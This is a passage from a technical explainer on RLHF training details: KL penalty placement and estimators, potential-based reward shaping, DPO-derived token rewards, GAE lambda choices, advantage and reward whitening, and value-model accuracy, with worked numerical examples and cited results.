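$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + K e)$$

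For two of the 2019 tasks, Huang and colleagues report a starting $\beta$ of 0.15, a target divergence of 6 and $K = n/10{,}000$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the last adjustment. If the divergence is 9 and $n$ is 512, the divergence is 50% above target, but clipping limits the error to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by about 1%, to 0.1515. At that rate $\beta$ takes about 68 adjustments to double, so the rule is too slow to stop a sudden jump in divergence.

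An adaptive $\beta$ might have helped in the two summarisation runs by Huang and colleagues that drifted far from the reference model. But it changes the objective during training, so total rewards from early and late batches are not comparable. The target divergence also has to suit the task, because the summed divergence tends to grow with length. A target of 6 was meant for continuations of 24 tokens.

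Some researchers now set $\beta$ to 0, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several papers that report better performance from doing so. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) associates this choice with algorithms that use rule-based rewards. The reported improvements are therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty when training on human preferences, where it guards against errors in a learned reward model.

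### KL in the reward or in the loss

In PPO the log-ratio is part of the reward, so it is a fixed number that weights $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates through it. Both methods are meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, but their gradients differ.

Take a single action and write $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The gradient of the KL divergence is

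$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell\,] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

The second term vanishes because probabilities add up to 1, so placing $-\beta\ell$ in the reward gives exactly the right gradient. Placing $\ell$ in the loss instead gives only the term that vanishes, since the reference model doesn't depend on $\theta$. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model, even though $\ell$ is an unbiased estimate of the divergence.

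GRPO avoids this failure with a different estimate, $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$, usually called K3. Differentiating it weights $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by $1 - e^{-\ell}$ instead of $\ell$:

| Policy's probability ÷ reference model's | Weight with $\ell$ in the reward | Weight with K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −19.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.111 |
| 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

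The two weights nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference model. When the policy makes a token 20 times more likely than the reference model does, K3 lowers the token's probability less than a third as strongly as the other weight. When the policy makes a token 20 times less likely, K3 raises its probability more than six times as strongly, so a rare sample can cause a very large update. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that using K3 in the loss minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, at each token.

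Each token in a response affects which prefixes come later. If " the" leads to a prefix where the policy and the reference model disagree strongly, the correct gradient attributes part of that disagreement to " the". Putting the KL term in the reward does this automatically, because the return from a token includes all later KL penalties. A loss on each token's own KL estimate ignores this effect, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the result a partial gradient at best. Liu and colleagues prove that half the squared log-ratio works as a loss, but they treat the whole response as one action. When applied to each token separately, that loss also ignores the token's effect on later prefixes.

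PPO's repeated passes over a batch also create a trade-off between putting the KL term in the reward and putting it in the loss. PPO corrects a KL term in the reward with its probability ratio and clipping, but Liu and colleagues say programmers usually omit this correction for a KL loss. However, the software computes the rewards only once per batch, so their log-ratios become slightly outdated, while a loss can use current probabilities.

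Shah and colleagues compared the log-ratio and K3, each placed in the reward and in the loss, by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They used RLOO, so there was no value model. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward and with K3 in the loss. It was often unstable with the log-ratio in the loss, and it collapsed partially or completely with K3 in the reward at every $\beta$ they tried.

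Of the two stable versions, putting the log-ratio in the reward worked better than putting K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy with both, so the penalty mostly reduced accuracy on these tasks. The experiment supports PPO's placement of the KL term but doesn't test how well either version restrains a policy that exploits a learned reward model.

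### Adding rewards without changing the goal

The standard rule applies a KL penalty at each token but adds the score only at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. In a summary that Huang and colleagues logged during training, the score at EOS was 4.50, and every other token received only a KL term. The value model has to estimate which tokens contributed to that score.

Rewards at intermediate tokens could help, but poorly chosen ones change what the policy learns. A bonus of 0.01 per token gives a 200-token response two extra points, so the policy learns to write longer responses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses like this can favour longer episodes.

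Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward has the form

$$F_t = \gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to a state. With $\gamma = 1$ the proof takes one line. In the sum over a response, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

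$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If the potential of a finished response is 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on the prompt, so every response to that prompt loses the same amount. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states that, for episodes of limited length, shaping shifts the objective by a constant and therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best.

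Suppose the potentials of the four prefixes in the example are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the finished response has potential 0. The extra rewards are then 0, 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Adding them to the standard rewards gives −0.02, 0.26, 0.20 and 0. These sum to 0.44, which is 0.94 minus the prompt's potential of 0.5. The extra rewards move credit from EOS to " is" and " Paris" without changing how the response compares with others.

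According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the guarantee requires that the shaping term use the same discount as the return and that the final potential be zero. If finished responses kept different potentials, those differences would act as extra score. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains, because otherwise the rewards change along with the policy and the usual proof no longer directly applies.

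Shaping doesn't change the true advantages either, because it lowers both $Q$ and $V$ at a prefix by $\Phi(s_t)$, whichever token comes next. With a perfect value model, shaping would therefore do nothing for PPO. It can only help by compensating for errors and noise in the estimates. The ideal potential is the value function, because the shaped reward $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ is then the token's advantage.

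### Token rewards from DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In place of a score, its loss uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, therefore read each term of the sum as a token reward. For the policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under the KL penalty, they show that

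$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward without the KL penalty, and $V^*$ is the value of a prefix under $\pi^*$ with the penalty included. The right-hand side is the original reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore turn a score for the whole response into useful rewards for individual tokens.

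A real DPO model learns from limited comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues offer only qualitative evidence that it assigns credit to the right tokens. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The rewards from a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model changed mainly at the false words. Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

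Zhong and colleagues use these token rewards in PPO, a method they call Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). Every token receives

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the last token also receives a reward model's score, multiplied by $\beta_3$. They include the score to prevent extremely long or short responses.

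Their theoretical argument compares two ways of searching for the best response. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that sees only total rewards may have to try all $A^H$ responses. A learner that sees exact token rewards can rule out all responses that start badly in the same way, so it needs at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1,\,H\}}$ tries. The number $\xi$ is small if an ideal language model gives some response a high probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of length three and $\xi = 1$, the learner needs at most four tries instead of up to eight.

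The proof assumes that the score of one response gives no information about any other. Language models generalise between similar responses, so the result probably overstates the harm done by a single score. A second theorem covers rewards learned from comparisons. If the rewards are linear in known features and the data cover good responses, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

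The experiments are more informative. Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with learned preference rewards and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Where the DPO reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
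| Standard PPO | not used | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | at EOS | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | at every token, with the total subtracted at EOS | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO also matched standard PPO with about an eighth of the data. That comparison is imperfect because standard PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined a DPO model with a 1-billion-parameter one. Comparing RTO, Semi-RTO and DDPO avoids this problem because all three give the same total reward at different times. Moving the reward from EOS to the individual tokens added about 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard.

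RS-PPO is strictly potential-based shaping. Its potential is the sum of the DPO rewards so far, and the subtraction at EOS brings it back to 0. The objective is therefore the same as in standard PPO, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, yet the results are about as good as RTO's. So most of the gain seems to come from the timing of the rewards. Because shaping can't help a perfect value model, the gain also suggests that PPO's value model was assigning credit poorly in these runs.

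*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) keeps this reward and gives more weight to difficult parts of a response.

### Dividing up the reward model's score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, and needs no DPO model. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's computation at a given position. If the weights for "It", " is", " Paris" and EOS were 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, a score of 1.0 would become rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2.

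The total reward stays the same, so the objective does too, and Chan and colleagues present the method as reward shaping that preserves the best policy. But PPO's gradient does change, because PPO leaves earlier rewards out of a token's return on the assumption that the prefix already fixes them. Here, those rewards depend on the score of the finished response, which later tokens affect. If replacing " Paris" with " Lyon" lowered the score from 1 to 0, the return from that token on would fall only from 0.8 to 0, because "It" and " is" receive the other 0.2. PPO would then understate the difference between the two tokens by a fifth. DPO's token rewards don't have this problem, because they depend only on the prefix and the token itself.

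Attention is also a doubtful measure of importance. *SCAR* (2025) calls it a heuristic proxy and uses Shapley values instead. The Shapley value of a piece of text is its average effect on the score when added to different combinations of the other pieces. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) obtains token rewards with SHAP and LIME, two general tools for explaining a model's output, and reports faster training and better results than its baselines. Both methods still divide the score of a finished response, so PPO's gradient has the same bias.

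RED, a 2024 method, trains a small probe on the reward model's internal states to predict what each token contributes to the score. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, RED improved PPO compared with giving every token equal credit.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) trains a network to split each sentence's reward among its tokens without changing the total. The network is trained alongside the policy, so the split keeps changing during training. In practice, the method uses each token's share to rescale that token's PPO advantage, then clips the result for stability.

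*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) trained token-level reward models for reasoning tasks and found that high accuracy on test comparisons didn't necessarily lead to better policies.

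## From token rewards to token advantages

Once every token has a reward, PPO still has to estimate its advantage. For this it compares the rewards with the value model's predictions.

Suppose the value model predicts returns of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the four prefixes of "It is Paris". The one-step error, which Lambert calls the temporal-difference residual, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

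The error is the reward for a token plus the change in the predicted return. No rewards follow EOS, so the value after it is 0.

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| " is" | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| " Paris" | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| EOS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each error would equal the token's true advantage if the values were exact. A trained value model's predictions are inexact, so PPO usually combines them with the rewards that followed the token.

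### Generalised advantage estimation

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced the usual way of combining them, GAE. It starts from estimates that use the observed rewards for $n$ tokens and the value model's prediction after that:

$$A_t^{(n)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+n-1} + V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} \delta_{t+l}$$

The second equality holds because the intermediate values cancel. If $N = T - t + 1$ tokens remain, counting the current one, there are $N$ such estimates. GAE takes a weighted average of them, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

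$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda) \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \lambda^{n-1} A_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{N-1} A_t^{(N)}$$

The weights add up to 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ is part of every estimate that looks more than $l$ tokens ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average therefore simplifies to

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

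Software uses the last form and works backwards from EOS. With $\lambda = 0.95$, EOS has an advantage of 0.10 and " Paris" has 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.345. Earlier tokens are computed the same way.

| Token | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.02 | 0.396 | 0.44 |
| " is" | 0.11 | 0.438 | 0.46 |
| " Paris" | 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.35 |
| EOS | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

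At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the token's own error. At $\lambda = 1$, the later values cancel, which leaves the return minus the value, $G_t - V(s_t)$. For "It", that is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44.

The token "It" did not change the expected return, so its error is just the KL penalty of 0.02. At $\lambda = 1$ it still gets an advantage of 0.44, because the response turned out better than the value model predicted at the start. Some other responses that begin with "It" will name the wrong city and give the same token a negative advantage. These differences average out over many samples.

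The token " is" raised the value by 0.1 and had a KL reward of 0.01. " Paris" raised the value by 0.3, the largest change in the response, and had a KL penalty of 0.05. However, " is" has a higher advantage than " Paris" at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ because its advantage also includes the improvement from " Paris". " Paris" has the highest advantage only at $\lambda = 0$. EOS has an advantage of 0.10 in every column because the final score was 0.10 higher than predicted.

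Even at $\lambda = 1$, the value model affects how credit varies within a response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbouring advantages then differ by the change in value between the two prefixes, if there are no rewards before the end. With the KL terms included, they differ by the one-step error. Here the advantages of "It" and " is" differ by 0.44 − 0.46 = −0.02.

### Bias and variance

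The harm done by a value model's mistakes depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the policy writes " Lyon" instead of " Paris", the value model still predicts 0.9, and the score is 0. With the same KL penalty, the advantage of " Lyon" is 0.25 at $\lambda = 0$, so PPO makes the false answer more probable. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is −0.05 − 0.6 = −0.65, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ it is −0.605.

This kind of mistake is a bias, because sampling more responses doesn't remove it. At $\lambda = 1$ the only prediction left in the formula is $V(s_t)$, which acts as a baseline, so an error in it adds noise but doesn't change the expected gradient. With a smaller $\lambda$, the formula also includes predictions for later prefixes. Those prefixes depend on the chosen token, so errors in their predicted values can favour the wrong token.

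The drawback of $\lambda = 1$ is that each token's advantage estimate includes noise from everything the policy writes later. With an accurate value model, the one-step errors of different tokens are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If 1,000 tokens contribute errors of equal variance, the variance of the first token's estimate is 1,000 times that of a single error when $\lambda = 1$ and about 10 times when $\lambda = 0.95$.

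Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the usual choice of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games. In those tasks, rewards accumulate over an episode, which makes the return very noisy. A language model's response usually gets only one score. If that score is 0 or 1 and there is no KL penalty, the variance of the return can't exceed 0.25, however long the response is. So reducing variance matters less than it did in the robot and Atari tasks, although it can still speed up training.

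### How the final score fades

Collecting the terms of GAE by reward and value shows how much each contributes:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \lambda^{k-t} r_k + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \lambda^{k-t-1} V(s_k) - V(s_t)$$

The score at EOS has a direct weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the advantage of token $t$. For "It" in the four-token example, that is $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ with summaries of up to 53 tokens. At that length, the score's weight in the first token's advantage is about 0.07, and the other 0.93 is on the value model's predictions for later prefixes. In a 1,000-token response, the score's weight in the first token's advantage is less than $10^{-22}$.

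The advantages of early tokens in a long response therefore depend almost entirely on the value model. If 100 tokens separated " Lyon" from the score and the value model kept predicting 0.9 until the end, the score would lower the advantage by only 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.005, leaving the false answer with an advantage of about 0.245.

This fading differs from a discount factor below 1, which changes the return that the policy is trained to maximise. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda$ changes only the advantage estimate, and if the value function is exact, that estimate is correct on average for every $\lambda$.

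The same fading can slow the value model's training. PPO software often sets the target for $V(s_t)$ to $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, using the same $\lambda$. In the example, the targets for the four prefixes are 0.896, 0.938, 0.945 and 1.0 at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 1$ they are the observed returns, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 and 1.0. For an early prefix of a long response, a target at $\lambda = 0.95$ consists mostly of the value model's own later predictions. The score first corrects predictions near the end, which then correct earlier ones over many updates while the policy keeps changing.

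### An early test of λ

*Back to Basics* (2024) compared $\lambda$ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 in PPO with a learned preference reward. The models were based on Llama-7B and trained on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward during training was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and lower with each smaller value.

Their explanation is that gradients are already less noisy when the policy starts as a pretrained language model, so reducing variance isn't worth the added bias. The experiment supports high values of $\lambda$ when training on human preferences, but it measures the reward model's score, not whether people prefer the responses. It also doesn't separate the effect of $\lambda$ from the quality of the particular value model used, and a better value model would make low values of $\lambda$ less harmful.

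### Pretraining the value model and separating λ

Long reasoning made the problem worse. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics without a KL penalty. An automatic check gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Ordinary PPO, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a value model that started as a copy of a reward model, made the responses much shorter and the results worse.

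The first cause Yuan and colleagues give for the collapse in length is that the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. A reward model tends to output lower numbers earlier in a response, so the copy predicts returns that rise from token to token, which produces positive errors. GAE adds these up, so the earliest tokens get the largest advantages whether or not they were good choices. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their advantages.

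The reward model outputs that Huang and colleagues printed for one summary show roughly how large the effect is. If a value model started with those outputs, then at $\lambda = 1$ and without KL terms, each token's advantage would be the final score minus the output at the previous token. This gives 0.65 − (−4.87) = 5.52 for the second token and 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41 for EOS. Huang and colleagues still start the value model from the reward model because earlier work found that this improves the first policy updates. Most of their summarisation runs trained well, so the bias seems to do less harm when responses are short.

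Yuan and colleagues propose a two-part remedy called Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before normal training, they freeze the policy, let it generate responses and train the value model to predict the observed returns. During normal training, they train the value model on targets with $\lambda = 1$, which carry the final score back to every prefix without shrinking it, and train the policy on advantages with $\lambda = 0.95$.

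The table gives their results as percentages of problems solved in one attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 | 46.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 |

The AIME score also depended on how long the value model was pretrained. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting beyond 100 steps of pretraining. The value model's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the quick phase as learning the range of the returns and the slow phase as learning which tokens help.

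They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping 1 for the value model:

| Policy's λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The last row's AIME and GPQA scores match those of the run without separate values of $\lambda$, so both models in that run probably used $\lambda = 1$. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy but provides little evidence about the benefit of a higher $\lambda$ for the value model.

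This result seems to contradict *Back to Basics*, where $\lambda = 1$ did best. The value model may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs and kept training it on full returns, which should make its predictions more reliable. The tasks, response lengths and rewards also differed.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use any value function without biasing its gradient, but their derivation shows this only for the baseline $V(s_t)$. Predictions for later prefixes remain in the formula when $\lambda$ is below 1, and they can bias the gradient, as in the " Lyon" example. Using separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the value model helps by giving the value model better targets, but its remaining errors still affect the policy in the same way.

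### Tying λ to response length

A fixed $\lambda$ looks the same distance ahead in every response. The weights of the errors add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ GAE looks about 20 tokens ahead, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make this distance proportional to the response length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

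With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, GAE's horizon is about 5% of the response length. The policy uses this $\lambda$, while the value model keeps $\lambda = 1$, as in VC-PPO.

| Response length | VAPO's λ | Score's weight on first token, VAPO | Score's weight on first token, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.623 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
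| 8,000 | 0.9975 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | less than 10⁻¹⁷⁷ |

For long responses, the score's weight on the first token approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The formula stops the weight from shrinking further with length, but the score still has almost no direct effect on the beginning of a response. In practice, the formula mainly affects tokens near the end. In an 8,000-token response, the score's weight on a token 400 places before the end is 0.37, compared with about $10^{-9}$ at a fixed 0.95.

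VAPO's $\lambda$ is below 0.95 for responses shorter than 400 tokens and reaches 0 at 20 tokens. The setting therefore suits long reasoning but would be a poor choice for short summaries, where a high $\lambda$ does little harm.

*VAPO* reports tests on the 2024 AIME with Qwen2.5-32B and automatically checked answers. The full method combines seven changes to PPO and scored 60%, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO. Three of the changes concern advantages and the value model:

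| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without length-based λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |

Removing any of the other four changes, which concern clipping, the loss and sampling, lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points gained by using all the changes together. The changes evidently depend on one another, so adding the length-based $\lambda$ to another method might not gain the 15 points lost by removing it here. Three repetitions of the full method reached 60 to 61%, which suggests that its score was not due to luck.

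The length-based formula compares less favourably with $\lambda = 1$. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with eight responses per prompt. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a version of VAPO scored 32.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 37.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one, while PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored 34.6% and 37.5%. The formula may therefore help mostly by avoiding the harm of a fixed $\lambda = 0.95$. But these were smaller models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the version of VAPO also used different clipping from PPO and an extra loss on correct responses.

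Wang and colleagues also compared an ordinary value model with their own, with the policy $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95 and 0. At 0, they used segments of the response instead of tokens. Their value model led to higher accuracy in all three cases, so better value estimates can help even at $\lambda = 1$, where they serve only as a baseline.

### Estimating advantages over segments

Length is a crude guide to how often GAE should rely on the value model, because many tokens only complete a word or a familiar phrase and barely change the chance of success. The value model's predictions still fluctuate at these tokens, and ordinary GAE includes them all in the advantage.

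Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, divide a response into segments and apply $\lambda$ only where a new segment begins. A segment begins at any token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. They reason that text within one step of an argument is easy to predict, while the start of a new step is more surprising. The backward calculation hardly changes:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat{A}_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if a segment begins at token } t+1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

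Within a segment, the intermediate values cancel, just as they do at $\lambda = 1$. The final score's weight in a token's advantage therefore shrinks with the number of later segments instead of the number of later tokens. If a 1,000-token response has 50 segment boundaries after the first token and $\lambda = 0.95$, the score's weight in the first token's advantage is 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077, close to its weight in a 53-token response under ordinary GAE.

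Gong and colleagues also derive a limit on the bias, for segments of equal length $M$ and value errors that may grow exponentially with the distance from the end. If the error at distance $d$ is at most $a e^{d/b}$, then the bias of the first token's advantage is at most

$$a\, e^{T/b} \left[ 1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/b} - \lambda} \right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $b = 100$, the bracket is 1.83 for segments of one token (ordinary GAE) and 1.18 for segments of 20 tokens. The 1 in the bracket comes from the error in $V(s_1)$, which doesn't bias the policy gradient because $V(s_1)$ is only a baseline. The part that can bias the gradient falls from 0.83 to 0.18, so longer segments reduce it by a larger proportion than they reduce the whole bracket.

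In preliminary experiments, however, Gong and colleagues found that equal segments did not make training more efficient. The derivation explains how segments can reduce bias, but not why low-probability tokens are good places to divide a response.

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Every version of PPO used a pretrained value model. The length-based version used $\alpha = 0.2$, which set GAE's lookahead to 20% of the response length. Scores are percentages.

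| Version of PPO | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 34.79 | 29.17 | 74.85 | 16.25 | 38.76 |
| Length-based λ | 35.42 | 25.42 | 78.39 | 16.33 | 38.89 |
| Segments | 38.54 | 30.21 | 77.56 | 17.62 | 40.98 |

Segments gained about two points on average. The length-based $\lambda$ again did about as well as $\lambda = 1$. In further tests, segments also beat $\lambda = 1$ with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, and with a 4-billion-parameter model on programming and science questions. At that size, every probability threshold from 0.05 to 0.9 beat the baselines on mathematics, so the method doesn't seem to need a precise definition of a segment.

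Gong and colleagues also tested the advantages directly. They sampled 32 continuations from the beginning and the end of each of several stretches of text, and used the difference in success rates as a reference. Segment-based advantages correlated more closely with this reference than ordinary GAE advantages did at any $\lambda$ they tried. The reference gives every token in a stretch the same advantage, so the test covers how credit is divided between parts of a response but not between neighbouring tokens.

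These remedies all come from work on tasks with long responses and automatic checks. For short responses and a learned preference reward, the test in *Back to Basics* still supports simply setting $\lambda$ near 1.

### Whitening advantages

PPO software commonly whitens the advantages before updating the policy, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues do this in each minibatch, the part of a batch used for one gradient step.

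If the four tokens of the example were a whole minibatch, their advantages at $\lambda = 0.95$ would have a mean of 0.320 and a standard deviation of 0.131:

| Token | Advantage | Whitened advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.396 | 0.58 |
| " is" | 0.438 | 0.90 |
| " Paris" | 0.345 | 0.19 |
| EOS | 0.10 | −1.68 |

The advantage of EOS changes sign, so PPO would now make stopping there less probable even though the response scored higher than predicted. The example exaggerates the effect because a real minibatch contains many responses, good and bad. Before clipping, subtracting the mean works like subtracting a baseline. The mean includes the token's own advantage, but this hardly matters with thousands of tokens. Long responses get more weight in the mean because it is taken over tokens rather than responses.

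Dividing by the standard deviation keeps policy updates similar in size when the scale of the scores changes. For example, doubling every reward and value would leave the whitened advantages the same. The drawback is that whitening scales even small differences up to a standard deviation of 1, and these may be mostly noise when all responses in a minibatch are about as good as predicted.

### Whitening rewards

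Some software also whitens the token rewards before it computes advantages. OpenAI's 2019 code does this without shifting the mean, and Huang and colleagues treat it as optional. The function subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and then adds the mean back:

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

The last term is the same for every token, so its sum over a response is proportional to the response's length. If the mean reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, the term is negative and penalizes each extra token.

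In the example, $\mu$ is 0.235 and $\sigma$ is 0.442. The rewards of −0.02, 0.01, −0.05 and 1.0 become −0.34, −0.27, −0.41 and 1.97. Whitening multiplies each token's reward by 2.26 and then subtracts 0.30. In a minibatch of 30-token summaries that all score 4.5, with no KL terms, it would subtract about 0.036 per token. Ten extra tokens would then lower a summary's total whitened reward by as much as a drop of 0.29 in the original score.

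Huang and colleagues compared PPO with and without reward whitening on summarisation, using learned reward models and three model sizes. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. The per-token penalty could explain the shorter summaries, although the experiment doesn't test this. The lower preference rate probably reflects length more than quality, since GPT-3.5 tended to prefer longer summaries in these tests.

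## How well the value model judges unfinished responses

Manvi and colleagues point out that to predict the return from a prefix, the value model has to learn both which responses earn a high reward and how the policy tends to continue. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected return is the probability that the policy will reach the correct answer from that prefix.

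Even a strong general model lacks information about how another model tends to continue a response. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 partial solutions to mathematics problems and asked it how likely an 8-billion-parameter model was to finish them correctly. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, even though the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter value model trained on the smaller model's actual results had an error of 0.051.

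### Training the value model

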